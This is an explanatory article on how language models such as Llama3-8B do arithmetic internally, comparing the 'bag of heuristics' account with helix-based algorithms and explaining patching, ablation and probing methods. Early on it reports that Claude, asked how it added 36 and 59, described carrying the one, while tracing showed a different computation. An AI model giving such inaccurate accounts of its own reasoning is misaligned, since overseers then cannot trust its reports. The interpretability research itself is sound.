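# Bags of heuristics and unified algorithms in language model arithmetic

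## How a language model answers a sum, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing and do not program the rules of arithmetic into it, but many such models can do sums. For example, Llama3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that Meta released in 2024, continues the text "226 - 68 =" with 158. It does this in a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input text to prediction, without writing out any working.

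The answer 158 is correct, but it doesn't show how the model computed it. A child who does this subtraction on paper borrows once from the tens and once from the hundreds, and a teacher can read those steps off the page. A forward pass leaves no such written record, and asking the model is not a reliable way to learn its method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model, Claude. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers traced the computation and instead found one path that estimated the rough size of the total and another that worked out its last digit.

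Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a network's internal values, what procedure the network carries out. They disagree about how language models do arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of units that each respond to some simple pattern in the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a structured procedure that works on a helix-shaped representation of numbers. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still called a unified understanding an open problem.

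### From the prompt to the answer

The disagreement is about one stretch of a route whose outline is fairly well established. The model starts by cutting the text into tokens, the units that it reads and writes. Llama3-8B has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the prompt comes to four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The digits 2, 2 and 6 never appear as separate symbols. That already makes schoolbook borrowing awkward, since the network would first have to recover the digits from the token. (Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read one digit at a time might turn out to work differently.)

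Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama3-8B, and this vector passes through 32 layers. Every layer adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and at position $t$ and layer $l$ it is

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from its feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a weighted sum, $m = \sum_n k_n v_n$: neuron $n$ has a fixed vector $v_n$, and its activation $k_n$, which depends on the input, determines how much of that vector goes into the residual stream.

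When a language model answers "226 - 68 =", the MLP in its first layer first adds numerical detail to each number token. Nikankin and colleagues found one neuron there that responds to numbers ending in 8, such as 68, and another that responds to numbers above 100, such as 226. A handful of attention heads then copy the information accumulated at each token to the last position, the equals sign, where the model predicts the answer. Three of these heads serve all four arithmetic operations. Counting layers from 0, the head that copies the operator is in layer 2, the one for the second number is in layer 15, and the one for the first number is in layer 16. The last position then holds everything the sum requires, and the MLPs in the upper half of the network add vectors that favor the token 158. The model turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and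 then turns the logits into probabilities. The token 158 has the highest logit, so the model outputs it.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, reached nearly the same conclusion by cutting connections between tokens. They tested Llama-3-8B on sums of the form A + B + C. Through roughly the first half of the layers, they stopped the tokens from passing on anything about the particular numbers in the sum. They then let the last token read from the others only in layers 15 and 16, the same two layers where Nikankin and colleagues had found the heads that copy the numbers. After that, the last token had to finish the calculation alone. The restricted model still got 99.5% of the sums that the full model had got right, but the same cut preserved only 85% of the correct answers on A + B and 71% on multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues also found that multiplication needed 20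 attention heads, while each of the other operations needed 6, and that several of the extra heads are above layer 16. "Copy the numbers across, then compute" is therefore a good description of addition and subtraction in this model, but a less accurate one of multiplication.

What the late MLPs do with the numbers once they have them is the disputed part.

### How researchers test what a component does

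The main tool is activation patching: replacing an internal activation with one from another run, to see what that part of the network causes. For the running example, the researcher first gives the model a different sum, say "21 + 17 =", and saves the activations. Then she runs "226 - 68 =", but overwrites one component, perhaps a single MLP layer, with its saved value from the other sum. If the component matters, the probability of 158 should fall and that of 38 should rise. Nikankin and colleagues score the effect with a formula that simplifies to

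$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $r$ is the right answer (158), $r'$ is the answer to the other sum (38), and the star marks probabilities after the patch. Suppose a patch takes 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The two fractions are then 5 and 3, their average is 4, and the effect is 3. Because the score depends on ratios, a rise from a very small starting probability counts for a lot, which might look worrying. But when Nikankin and colleagues used logits in place of probabilities, the same components came out on top.

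Patching reveals only components that are sensitive to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt locates those that register the language. The paper also distinguishes two directions of patching. Putting activations from the other prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, while the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If either of two components could produce the answer alone, disturbing one of them changes nothing, and the necessity test misses both. Similarly, in arithmetic, if many neurons each push toward 158, a test that disturbs them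 one at a time will make each look less important than the group is.

Patching also revealed the route. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced it in four models that are now old: GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B, and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic. As a control, they swapped activations between sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component that carries the operands (the numbers going into the sum) should still have an effect, while swapping one that carries the result should have hardly any. In GPT-J, the late MLPs at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale, when the results differed, and for 4.4% when they matched. This suggests that these layers carry the result, but the experiment doesn't show how they get it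 from the operands.

In ablation, a less precise method, the researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and sees what the model loses. For example, the head in layer 15 copies 68 to the last position. If the researcher replaces the head's output with its average over all arithmetic prompts, the last position receives a mixture of possible second numbers instead of 68. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

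Once researchers know which components matter, they can propose a circuit, a subset of the model's components that accounts for most of its behavior on a task. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example, simpler than real circuits, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", one neuron responds to the combination of the two and raises the logit of "Prize", and no other component matters.

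Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, $c$ is the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $\emptyset$ the model with every component ablated. If the fully ablated model scores 0.2, the whole model 1.0 and the circuit 0.968, then $F = 0.768/0.8 = 0.96$, which is the average they report for Llama3-8B across the four operations. This figure is high, but it does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of sums right. Whenever $NL(c)$ is below 1, some other token has a higher logit than the correct one, so the circuit alone would answer that prompt wrongly, even if only by a narrow margin. Mamidanna and colleagues use "faithfulness"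 for a stricter measure, the proportion of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also gets right. Faithfulness figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which measure each paper uses.

Linear probes test at what point the result can be read from the network's internal state. A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that predicts the answer from the residual stream at one layer and position. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to choose among 1,000 possible answers and tested them on unseen prompts. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from about layer 16 upward. For "226 - 68 =", this would mean that 158 cannot yet be read when the numbers reach the equals sign, but becomes readable as the late MLPs process them. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, so the patching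 results are also needed.

### Three possible explanations

The model may have memorized the sums. There are 45,451 subtractions in which both numbers lie between 0 and 300 and the result is not negative, and a network with eight billion parameters could plausibly store a table of that size. If the model works this way, it should do well on sums that appeared often enough in its training text and have to guess on the rest.

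The model may instead apply many narrow rules, none of which can do subtraction by itself. Suppose one rule favors every answer between 150 and 180, and another favors every answer ending in 8. Both rules support 158, 168 and 178, so the model needs further rules to choose among them. A model like this should handle most unseen sums, because the rules respond to patterns that new sums share with old ones. But its accuracy should be uneven, because the rules cover some sums better than others. Its wrong answers should often be partly right (168 instead of 158, for example), and it should fail on numbers outside the range for which the rules formed.

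The remaining candidate is a unified algorithm, a single procedure that reaches the right answer by the same steps for every input in some domain. Column subtraction is an example, but the procedure need not resemble anything taught in school. A model that had one should do as well on unseen sums in that domain as on familiar ones, and its errors should trace back to a step that went wrong. Networks can learn such algorithms. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts the clean algorithms in small models that specialize in arithmetic with the mixture of lookup tables and estimates in Claude. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, claims that Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, has a single addition module that it also uses for questions about days and months.

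In practice, these predictions are hard to tell apart from accuracy scores alone. On single-token sums with numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. A table with gaps could produce scores like these, and so could a large set of rules or a general procedure that uses slightly imprecise internal numbers. It is also hard to find sums that the model certainly didn't see in training, because Meta has not published Llama 3's training text. A model might also combine these methods, using a few stored answers alongside a more general procedure.

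### Why the kind of mechanism may matter

The dispute also raises the philosophical question of whether competence explains a language model's correct answers. Someone who guesses that 226 - 68 is 158 has a true answer but does not know it. On one view of knowledge, a true answer counts as known only if it is creditable to a competence, which is the agent's own disposition to succeed at a kind of task under suitable conditions. A success is creditable to a competence when the competence, and not luck, explains it. If that view is right, usually producing the correct token may not be enough for Llama3-8B to know the answer. A general procedure for subtraction looks like a competence on anyone's account, and a stored table looks at best like a competence to recall. It is harder to say whether many narrow rules that happen to agree on 158 amount to a competence. The question can be asked without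 first deciding whether a language model has beliefs, because it concerns what explains the success.

### Which models the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from small open models asked for an immediate answer. Patching requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers have only when the developer releases the parameters. The experiments are also much simpler when the whole answer is one token, which rules out many models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested arithmetic only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, October 2026) studied five models, none above eight billion parameters, and in its main experiments scored only the first token of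 each answer. The notable exception is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. Anthropic says that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the computation.

Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, often work under different conditions, because they can write out their reasoning before they answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports models using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Each token takes a separate forward pass that can read the text already written, so a model can write down a borrowed digit and use it in a later step. An explanation of how Llama3-8B gets from "226 - 68 =" to 158 covers only one such pass. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-rithmetic*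 that frontier models make mistakes in long additions when the prompt asks for just the answer, but they examined only the models' written answers, not the neurons.

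## Neurons that respond to simple number patterns

After the attention heads copy 226, the minus sign and 68 to the last position, 16 MLP layers of Llama3-8B turn them into 158. Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) argue that these layers produce the answer through many neurons, none of which does the subtraction. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, and together they support 158 more than any other number.

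The tests used Llama3-8B, the larger Llama3-70B, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The problems covered all four operations, with numbers from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token. Division means whole-number division, so 45 ÷ 4 counts as 11. Each prompt contained only the problem, because worked examples might have brought in components that are not directly involved in arithmetic. The older models did badly under these conditions. Pythia-6.9B got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J got 23% and 9%. The account therefore rests mainly on the two Llama models, and the examples below come from Llama3-8B.

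### From whole layers to 3,200 neurons

For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues used 100 problems that the model answers correctly to find the circuit, and another 100 to evaluate it. The circuit that scored 0.96 for faithfulness (0.90 for multiplication, the lowest of the four operations) includes every MLP layer in full. Most of the neurons in a layer may have nothing to do with arithmetic, so they then patched individual neurons. In layer 17, for example, a few neurons had a large effect on the answer and the rest had very little.

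They then kept only the most influential neurons in each of the 16 layers and set the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 neurons for each operation.

The four sets of 3,200 neurons overlap only partly. For any two operations, an average of 54% of the neurons that matter to at least one matter to both. The model therefore uses many of the same neurons for "226 - 68 =" and "226 + 68 =", but also many that it uses for only one of them. For this reason, Nikankin and colleagues treat the operations as four separate circuits at this level of detail.

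### What a neuron detects and what it adds

To find out what these neurons do, they adopted a way of reading MLPs that Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. On this reading, a neuron has a key and a value. The key is a set of weights that determines which inputs activate the neuron. In GPT-J and Pythia, the activation of neuron $n$ is

$$k_n = \sigma(x \cdot w_n)$$

where $x$ is the input to the layer, $w_n$ is the key and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. (The Llama models multiply two such matches together, which doesn't affect the reading.) The value is the neuron's fixed vector $v_n$. Geva and colleagues had found that in ordinary text, keys respond to topics or short phrases and values favor words that could plausibly come next. Nikankin and colleagues guessed that in arithmetic, keys would respond to patterns in the numbers and values would favor answers that go with those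 patterns.

To examine a neuron's key, one runs the model on every problem in the range and plots the neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that responds to the last digit of the second number produces evenly spaced stripes. A neuron that responds to the result of a subtraction produces diagonal bands, because all the problems with the same result lie on one diagonal. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 has high activations when the result is between 150 and 180, as it is for 226 - 68, which equals 158.

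To read the value, the researchers used the logit lens, a method published by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020. It treats the vector $v_n$ as if it were the model's final state and converts it directly into logits, which show which tokens the neuron favors. In one particularly clear case, the ten number tokens that a multiplication neuron in layer 30 favors most are all multiples of 13, including 585, 936 and 546. The same neuron responds to multiples of 13 among the input numbers. This rule is sound because 13 is prime, so a product is a multiple of 13 exactly when at least one of its factors is.

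Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron like this a direct heuristic because its activation depends on the result and its value promotes results that fit the pattern. Other neurons, called indirect heuristics, respond to just one of the two numbers. For instance, a subtraction neuron in layer 16 responds when the second number ends in 8, as 68 does, but the tokens its value promotes most are 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection with subtracting 68. Nikankin and colleagues think the values of indirect heuristics often hold information for later layers to process rather than an answer, although they did not trace which later neurons use it.

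### How the neurons got their labels

After looking through many activation grids by eye, the researchers settled on five types of heuristic.

| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example in Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or result within an interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or result with a certain remainder | Subtractions with results divisible by 8 |
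| Digit pattern | An operand or result with certain digits in certain places | Subtractions whose second number ends in 8 |
| Identical operands | Two equal numbers | Subtractions such as 57 - 57, where the neuron favors 0 |
| Multi-result | Two to four unrelated results (division only) | Divisions that give 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

A simple rule then decides whether a neuron matches a particular heuristic. Let $P_H$ be the set of sums that fit the heuristic, and let $P_n$ be an equally large set containing the sums that activate the neuron most. The score is the overlap:

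$$\text{score} = \frac{|P_H \cap P_n|}{|P_H|}$$

A neuron gets the label if its score is at least 0.6, and it can have several labels. For direct heuristics, the rule first multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's value gives to the correct answer, so a neuron scores well only if it both fires for the right sums and gives their answers high logits.

For example, 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions in the range have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron gets the label "result from 150 to 180" if at least 2,530 of the 4,216 subtractions that activate it most strongly have results in that interval. With this rule, Nikankin and colleagues labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. Most of the rest show patterns that nobody could describe clearly.

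How much the 91% figure means depends on the label. A neuron that had nothing to do with subtraction would score about 0.09 on "result from 150 to 180", so 0.6 is a demanding threshold for that label. But the range labels also include much wider intervals. Results from 0 to 100 make up 56% of all the subtractions, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.56 on that label, and even a slight tendency to fire for small results could carry it past 0.6. There are also many labels to try. The modulo type alone has 83 remainders, and each can apply to the first number, the second number or the result. The researchers had no independent way to check the labels, and they chose 0.6 by judging the false matches and the missed ones by hand.

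Some later evidence suggests that a neuron's labels can depend on the format of the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same rule and threshold to neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for equations, code and word problems alike. Nearly all of these neurons got at least one label in every format, but on average only 30.6% got exactly the same types of label in all three.

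### How small contributions single out 158

Suppose three neurons are active for "226 - 68 =". The first raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, as the real neuron in layer 24 does. The second does this for numbers that end in 8, and the third for numbers with a 5 in the tens place. Each adds 0.6 to the logit of every number that fits its pattern and doesn't change the other logits. The amounts in this example are invented, and real neurons are much less tidy.

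| Candidate answer | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit 5 | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 168 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 157 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 258 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 148 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 294 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number 158 is the only one from 0 to 999 that fits all three patterns, so it has the highest logit. It doesn't win by much, however. To get a probability, the model raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all the tokens:

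$$P(158) = \frac{e^{z_{158}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the 1,000 number tokens start out equally likely and we ignore all other tokens, the probability of 158 is only about 0.5%. The rest is spread over the other 999 numbers, of which 20 fit two of the patterns, 188 fit one and 791 fit none.

Suppose there are ten neurons of each kind instead of one. The total for 158 rises to 18, the totals for the 20 nearest rivals rise to 12, and the probability of 158 rises to about 95%. Each neuron is no better at subtraction than before, but the contributions add up. Because the probabilities depend exponentially on the logits, a lead of 6 makes 158 about 400 times as likely as any one of these rivals. Many weak, unspecific neurons could therefore produce a confident, exact answer together.

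But the example assumes that the right neurons are already active. One of them responds to a 5 in the tens place. In 226 - 68, the tens digit is 5 only because the units column has borrowed from it. Otherwise it would be 6. So a neuron that reliably responds to the tens digit of the result must either receive an input that already reflects the borrow or work out the borrow from the two numbers. Detecting a rough range is easier. If the residual stream carries the approximate sizes of both numbers, a neuron can weight one positively and the other negatively and respond to the difference. That difference isn't enough to determine the last digit, where 6 minus 8 has to give 8. Adding up contributions can therefore explain how the model picks 158 once its neurons have detected certain properties of the answer, but not how they detect them.

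### Switching the neurons off

The labels come from correlations between activations and sums. Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the neurons contribute to the answers as the labels suggest.

In one experiment, researchers set to zero every neuron labeled with a given heuristic, such as "the first number is even". They then tested the model on 100 sums that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't, all of which the intact model answers correctly. Accuracy on the sums that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other sums.

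The model still got about two thirds of the fitting sums right for two reasons. First, some neurons don't respond to sums that they should respond to, so removing them doesn't affect those sums. Second, the neurons overlap in what they detect. In the invented example, removing all ten range neurons would leave 158 tied with 58, 258 and the seven other numbers that end in 58. But the real model has many overlapping ranges and remainders, so the neurons that are left can often still separate the right answer from other candidates.

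The method partly explains the difference between the two groups of sums. A neuron is labelled with a pattern because it is most active on sums that fit the pattern, and zeroing it has little effect on sums where it is barely active. Some difference was therefore expected whatever the neurons were doing. But the method did not guarantee that removing the neurons would make correct answers wrong, so this result is evidence that they supported those answers.

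The other experiment started from individual arithmetic problems. For each problem, Nikankin and colleagues listed the heuristics it fits. For "226 - 68 =", these include an even first number, a second number ending in 8, and a result between 150 and 180. They then ablated the neurons that best matched those heuristics. As a control, they ablated the same number of neurons, chosen at random from heuristics that the problem doesn't fit. Accuracy fell much further when they ablated the matching neurons. The effect appeared in all four models and was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia or GPT-J.

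This is the better evidence for the labels, because the choice of neurons depended only on the labels and the sum itself, not on any measurement of which neurons mattered for that sum. The labels therefore have some predictive value, even if many of them are rough. The reservation about inactive neurons still applies, since the sum would not have strongly activated most of the control neurons.

### The same neurons during training

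A model might begin with one method of doing arithmetic and later replace it with another. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B, whose creators published copies of the model saved during training. They examined copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the final model at step 143,000. Before step 23,000, the model's arithmetic was too poor to study.

The researchers found no sudden change of method. In each earlier copy of the model, they measured the share of the final model's heuristic neurons that already had the same label, and this share rose gradually over training. The earlier copies also had heuristic neurons that later dropped out, but these contributed less. The neurons that would survive to the end accounted for 79% of the contribution of all the heuristic neurons when only they were kept, averaged over the copies.

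They also repeated the ablation of neurons matched to individual sums at each stage, using 50 correctly answered sums per operation. Removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is "unlikely".

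This is good evidence against the idea that an entirely separate mechanism did the arithmetic early on and then faded away. If Pythia had a second way to do the sums, removing the heuristic neurons should have left some of its accuracy intact. But the experiment can't exclude an algorithm that runs through those same neurons. It removed 25 neurons per layer, about 450 over 18 layers, all picked because they match the sum. If they were carrying out steps of a general procedure, removing them would stop that procedure too.

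Pythia-6.9B is also an odd choice for finding an algorithm. After training, it gets only 4% of these subtractions right. It gets 75% of the divisions right, but half of them have the answer 0. The model can do some arithmetic, since Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 77.2% accuracy on easier additions, with numbers below 100 and instructions in the prompt. Still, the way its heuristics developed may be a poor guide to how Llama3-8B, which gets 96% of subtractions right, learned to do them. Researchers outside Meta couldn't repeat the study on Llama3-8B without copies of the model saved during its training.

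### Why some sums come out wrong

Nikankin and colleagues took 50 sums that Llama3-8B gets right and 50 that it gets wrong, and counted the heuristic neurons whose patterns each sum fits. On average, the sums it gets wrong had more matching neurons. This is contrary to the expectation that a model relying on a collection of heuristics would fail where few of them apply.

The researchers then measured how much the heuristic neurons added to the logit of the correct answer, which depends on how strongly each neuron fired and how much its value favors the correct token. By this measure, the sums the model got right did have a slight advantage. The researchers conclude that errors come mainly from weak support for the correct answer rather than a shortage of heuristics. For example, a neuron that responds when the first number is even might fail to fire for 226, or a neuron for results from 150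 to 180 might favor 170 strongly and 158 only a little.

The first finding counts against the simple idea of a gap in the collection. The second is less informative, partly because a slight difference between averages is weak evidence with only 50 sums in each group. It also covers only the total support for the correct token, while the model's answer depends on whether that token has more support than every other token. Suppose that in the invented example 158 keeps its total of 18, but some neurons misfire and raise the total for 168 from 12 to 19. The model now answers 168, although support for 158 hasn't changed. To explain the errors, it would help to compare the support for the correct answer with the support for the wrong answer that beat it, and then find the neurons responsible for the difference.

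### Whether this leaves room for an algorithm

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* states in its abstract that the models use neither robust algorithms nor memorization. Belinkov, a coauthor, put this a little more cautiously a year later in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025), calling it the "bag of heuristic hypothesis" and placing it somewhere between memorizing and generalizing.

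The neurons' mismatched patterns give some support to the stronger version. Someone designing a procedure for subtraction would have no use for a neuron that detects results divisible by 8 and another that detects results from 150 to 180, let alone thousands of neurons with overlapping patterns. The model's occasional mistakes add little support, because a slightly imprecise general procedure would also make some. But how mismatched the patterns look depends on the descriptions that the researchers chose.

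Those descriptions are a weakness, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. They looked for patterns that people can easily recognize, and they tested a limited set of intervals, remainders and digit templates. In their own example, a neuron that fires when the second number is between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200". One addition neuron in layer 31 has labels for a tens digit of 6 and for results that end in 64, yet seven of its ten most favored tokens end in 63. A description that isn't on the list might better explain what such a neuron contributes. Because the labels only describe separate patterns, a researcher using them will find separate patterns even in a system where they fit together.

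Another limitation is that the researchers identified the important neurons using only arithmetic problems that the model answers correctly. This is a sensible way to find what produces correct answers, and Naganna and colleagues did the same. But a neuron that mostly interferes, for instance by favoring 168 when the answer is 158, may not make the top 200. The results could therefore leave out many harmful neurons and make the model's arithmetic look tidier than it is. This matters most for multiplication, where Llama3-8B gets 16% of the problems wrong. It also affects the study of errors, which examined wrong answers using neurons selected for their role in correct ones.

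The most serious difficulty is that the same neuron could belong to either a bag of heuristics or a unified algorithm. Any procedure that produces 158 one digit at a time needs some component that is active when the last digit is 8. A researcher who examined that component alone would find that it fires for results ending in 8 and promotes tokens ending in 8, and she would label it a digit-pattern heuristic. The label would be correct, but it wouldn't tell her whether the neuron is one of many unconnected detectors or the output of an orderly calculation.

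Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that many heuristic neurons belong to larger groups that each handle one digit position. In Llama3-8B, they looked for groups of neurons whose activations depend on a single column of the sum (units, tens or hundreds). They then replaced one group's activations with those from a different sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group handles only the units digit, transferring its activations from the second sum to the first should produce 573. For additions, the model switched to the predicted hybrid answer in 51% of cases for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

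The neurons most sensitive to each column showed patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues found, usually in the expected group. For example, a neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. On this view, "result from 900 to 999" is how "the hundreds digit is 9" appears when one examines a single neuron in isolation.

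Baeumel and colleagues describe this comparison as small and exploratory. Their groups are also far less selective than the 200 neurons per layer, since on average about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to some group. These experiments also used sums without carrying, where the columns are independent, so a model could solve them with three separate sets of heuristics and no procedure to connect them. The results do show that the neurons are organized to some extent by digit position, which one wouldn't expect from the phrase "bag of heuristics".

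The original paper also contains a hint of organization. Nikankin and colleagues describe the combination of heuristics as unordered, which fits the direct heuristics, since their contributions to the logits add up. But they also suggest that the indirect heuristics supply information that later neurons need. If so, the order matters. For example, a neuron that registers the 8 in 68 has to act before a neuron that uses it to detect the last digit of 158. Tracing those connections would show whether they follow a regular pattern or differ from one neuron to the next.

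Both ablation experiments show that the labelled neurons help to produce correct answers, but they were not designed to test whether those neurons are separate heuristics or steps in an algorithm. Testing that requires explaining how the neurons' inputs represent numbers and how a property of the result arises from the two operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for such an explanation in GPT-J, one of the four models studied here, and describe its most important addition neurons as periodic functions of the two numbers and their sum.

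## Adding by rotating number representations

Researchers first found addition by angles in small networks trained only on sums, and later looked for it in language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that does addition modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. The network turns each number into angles on five circles, adds the angles and converts the result into an answer. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, then studied GPT-2-XL, a general language model, after training it further on additions with numbers up to 260. They found periodic features, which return to the same value at regular intervals, such as every tenth number. The strongest had periods of about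 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and appeared both in the tokens for the numbers and in the model's scores for possible answers.

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that general language models also add by using angles, even without extra training on sums. They call the method the Clock algorithm, the name Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had given it in the small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. GPT-J did far better than in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, but these sums used smaller numbers and the prompt told it to output only a number. Although Llama was the most accurate, Kantamneni and Tegmark did most of the detailed work on GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler.

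### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied how GPT-J represents a single number. They ran the model on the numbers up to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform breaks a sequence into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each one. Most of the waves were weak, but those with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. The representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 also lay close to a straight line along the direction in which they varied most. GPT-J therefore seemed to represent both a number's size and its position in several repeating cycles.

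They combined the two in one formula:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the token for the number $a$. $B(a)$ is a list of nine values: the number itself, then a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, fitted separately at each layer, maps these nine values to the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream.

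With only one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. As $a$ grows, its point moves steadily along the length of the spring and circles its axis once every $T$ numbers. With four periods, the point travels around four circles at different speeds while it moves along a single line. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call this shape a helix, though it can't be drawn.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgment in choosing the periods. The spike at period 2 disappears if the analysis includes one more number, and they chose the period 100 partly because our number system is decimal. They also limited the formula to two-digit inputs because GPT-J's representations jump at the number 100, which suggests that the model stores three-digit numbers differently.

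### 27 + 48 on the circles

On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times n/T$. For period 10, each step is 36°. The number 27 is two full turns plus 252°, the same position as 7, and 48 is at 288°, the same position as 8. The two angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°. The digit at 180° is 5, so 27 + 48 ends in 5.

For period 100, each step is 3.6°, so 27 is at 97.2° and 48 is at 172.8°. These angles add up to 270°, which is the position of 75.

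| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 48 | Total | Position on the circle | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360° | 0° | The answer ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540° | 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | 270° | The answer is 75 (or 175) |

There is no separate step for carrying. When we add 27 and 48 on paper, 7 and 8 make 15, and the 1 moves to the tens column. On the period-100 circle, all of 27 and all of 48 contribute to the angle, so the extra ten is already in the total. However, 75 and 175 fall at the same point on this circle. The linear part of the helix could distinguish them, and some of GPT-J's neurons also favor answers with a period of 200, which may serve the same purpose.

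The network can't just add 252 and 288, though, because it stores cosines and sines and not angles. If it added the two points on the period-10 circle as vectors, the result would point to 270°, halfway between them. To get the angle of the sum, it needs products:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

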